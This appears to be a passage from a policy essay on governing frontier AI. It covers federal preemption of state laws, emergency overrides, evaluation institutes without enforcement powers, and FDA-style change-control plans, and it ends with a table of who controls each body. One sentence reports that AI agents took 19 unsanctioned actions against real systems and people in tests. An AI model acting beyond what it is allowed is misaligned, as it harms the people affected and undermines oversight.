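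The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a summary of a rewritten version that would let stricter state laws survive. Industry groups want one national standard. As an example of conflicting rules, Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, cited rules that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can keep to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts do burden companies, especially small ones.

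Congress found it very hard to end presidents' emergencies because it needed enough votes to override a veto. State AI laws are easier to protect, because overriding them takes a new federal statute and Congress can keep them in place by doing nothing. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. They can block a bill that weakens state laws, but to pass strict national rules over a veto they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Both parties have backed rules for the most advanced models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

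State laws also have a weakness in emergencies. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages and penalties that result from complying with an order issued under it. If the president ordered a developer to supply a model, the developer might use this protection against a fine under New York's law. Such an order would also bind OpenAI or Anthropic even if OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust objected.

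### Institutes that can test but not compel

Outside the United States and China, governments mostly regulate models that companies elsewhere have built. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, as of 30 July 2026. None of their named AI safety or evaluation institutes had enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions had an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found.

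The survey, a working paper whose counts may change, found 136 provisions on testing AI, six of them in binding law. Ninety involved self-assessment, and most named a kind of test without defining what counts as passing. Among the provisions on assessing risk, 21 named cyberattacks and only five named the concentration of power.

Britain's AI Security Institute is capable but has little authority. It tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and has found serious problems, including 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents against real systems and people during ten test runs. But ministers created it in 2023 without legislation, and within 15 months they had renamed it and narrowed its remit from safety to security. It tests only what companies choose to submit. It cannot delay a release, and nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses access.

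Lacking legal powers may help an institute get access to models, since a company has more reason to share a model with a tester than with a prosecutor. Published findings can also embarrass a company into acting. One expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance works where companies expect to need the government's goodwill for years, but it is much less likely to work on a foreign developer that the government can neither license nor tax.

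### The case for flexible rules

Perhaps the best defence of this soft law is that AI changes too fast for firmer rules. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer. The EU wrote duties for high-risk systems years before the standards those duties relied on were written. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, used the same argument against a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The data on constitutions and the history of Magna Carta also suggest that a rule that cannot change may not last.

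This is a strong argument for letting the technical content of a rule change quickly, but it does not settle who should be able to change it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates these questions for medical devices that use machine learning. The manufacturer submits a plan describing which changes it may make to the software and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes back to the FDA, which can also recall the device. Rost considers this plan the standout innovation among the arrangements he reviewed.

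The same approach could apply to a company's safety policy. Anthropic could tighten its safeguards immediately, but would need an outside body's approval or a public notice period of several months to loosen them. It might still have dropped its pledge to pause, since its reasons were serious, but it would have had to persuade someone outside the company. The FDA's experience may not fully apply to general-purpose models, which can change in far more ways than software that reads X-rays. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, but none that used generative AI.

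Flexibility is also less useful in rules about power than in rules about technology. A ban on using AI to stop a legislature from meeting does not need updating when a better model appears. None of the bodies in the table oversees how armed forces or intelligence agencies use AI, so such a ban would need a new enforcer.

| Body or rule | Who can change its rules | Who can remove its members | Who can enforce its decisions | What suspends it in an emergency |
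|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | The board, after notice to two attorneys general | The board | The board and the attorneys general, though staff can defeat the board by leaving | No clause, but a federal order could override it |
| Anthropic's trust | The trustees and company together, or a supermajority of stockholders alone | The trustees, who decide whom to elect each year | The directors it elects, and some stockholders in court | No clause, but a federal order could override it |
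| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | Anthropic, which employs those who apply it | Anthropic | Anthropic's own view that it lacks a significant lead |
| White House accord | The president and the companies | The president for the task force, and the companies for auditors and committees | Nobody directly | Any company can leave at any time |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Ministers | Ministers | Nobody | Companies can withhold models at any time |
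| EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member states, on the Commission's proposal | The Commission for the AI Office, and governments for national authorities | The Commission for general-purpose models, and mostly national authorities for high-risk systems | Police can use a high-risk system before authorisation, and national security uses are exempt throughout |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature and governor, unless Congress overrides them | The governor for the new office, and voters for the attorney general | The attorney general, in court | A federal order might protect a company from penalties |
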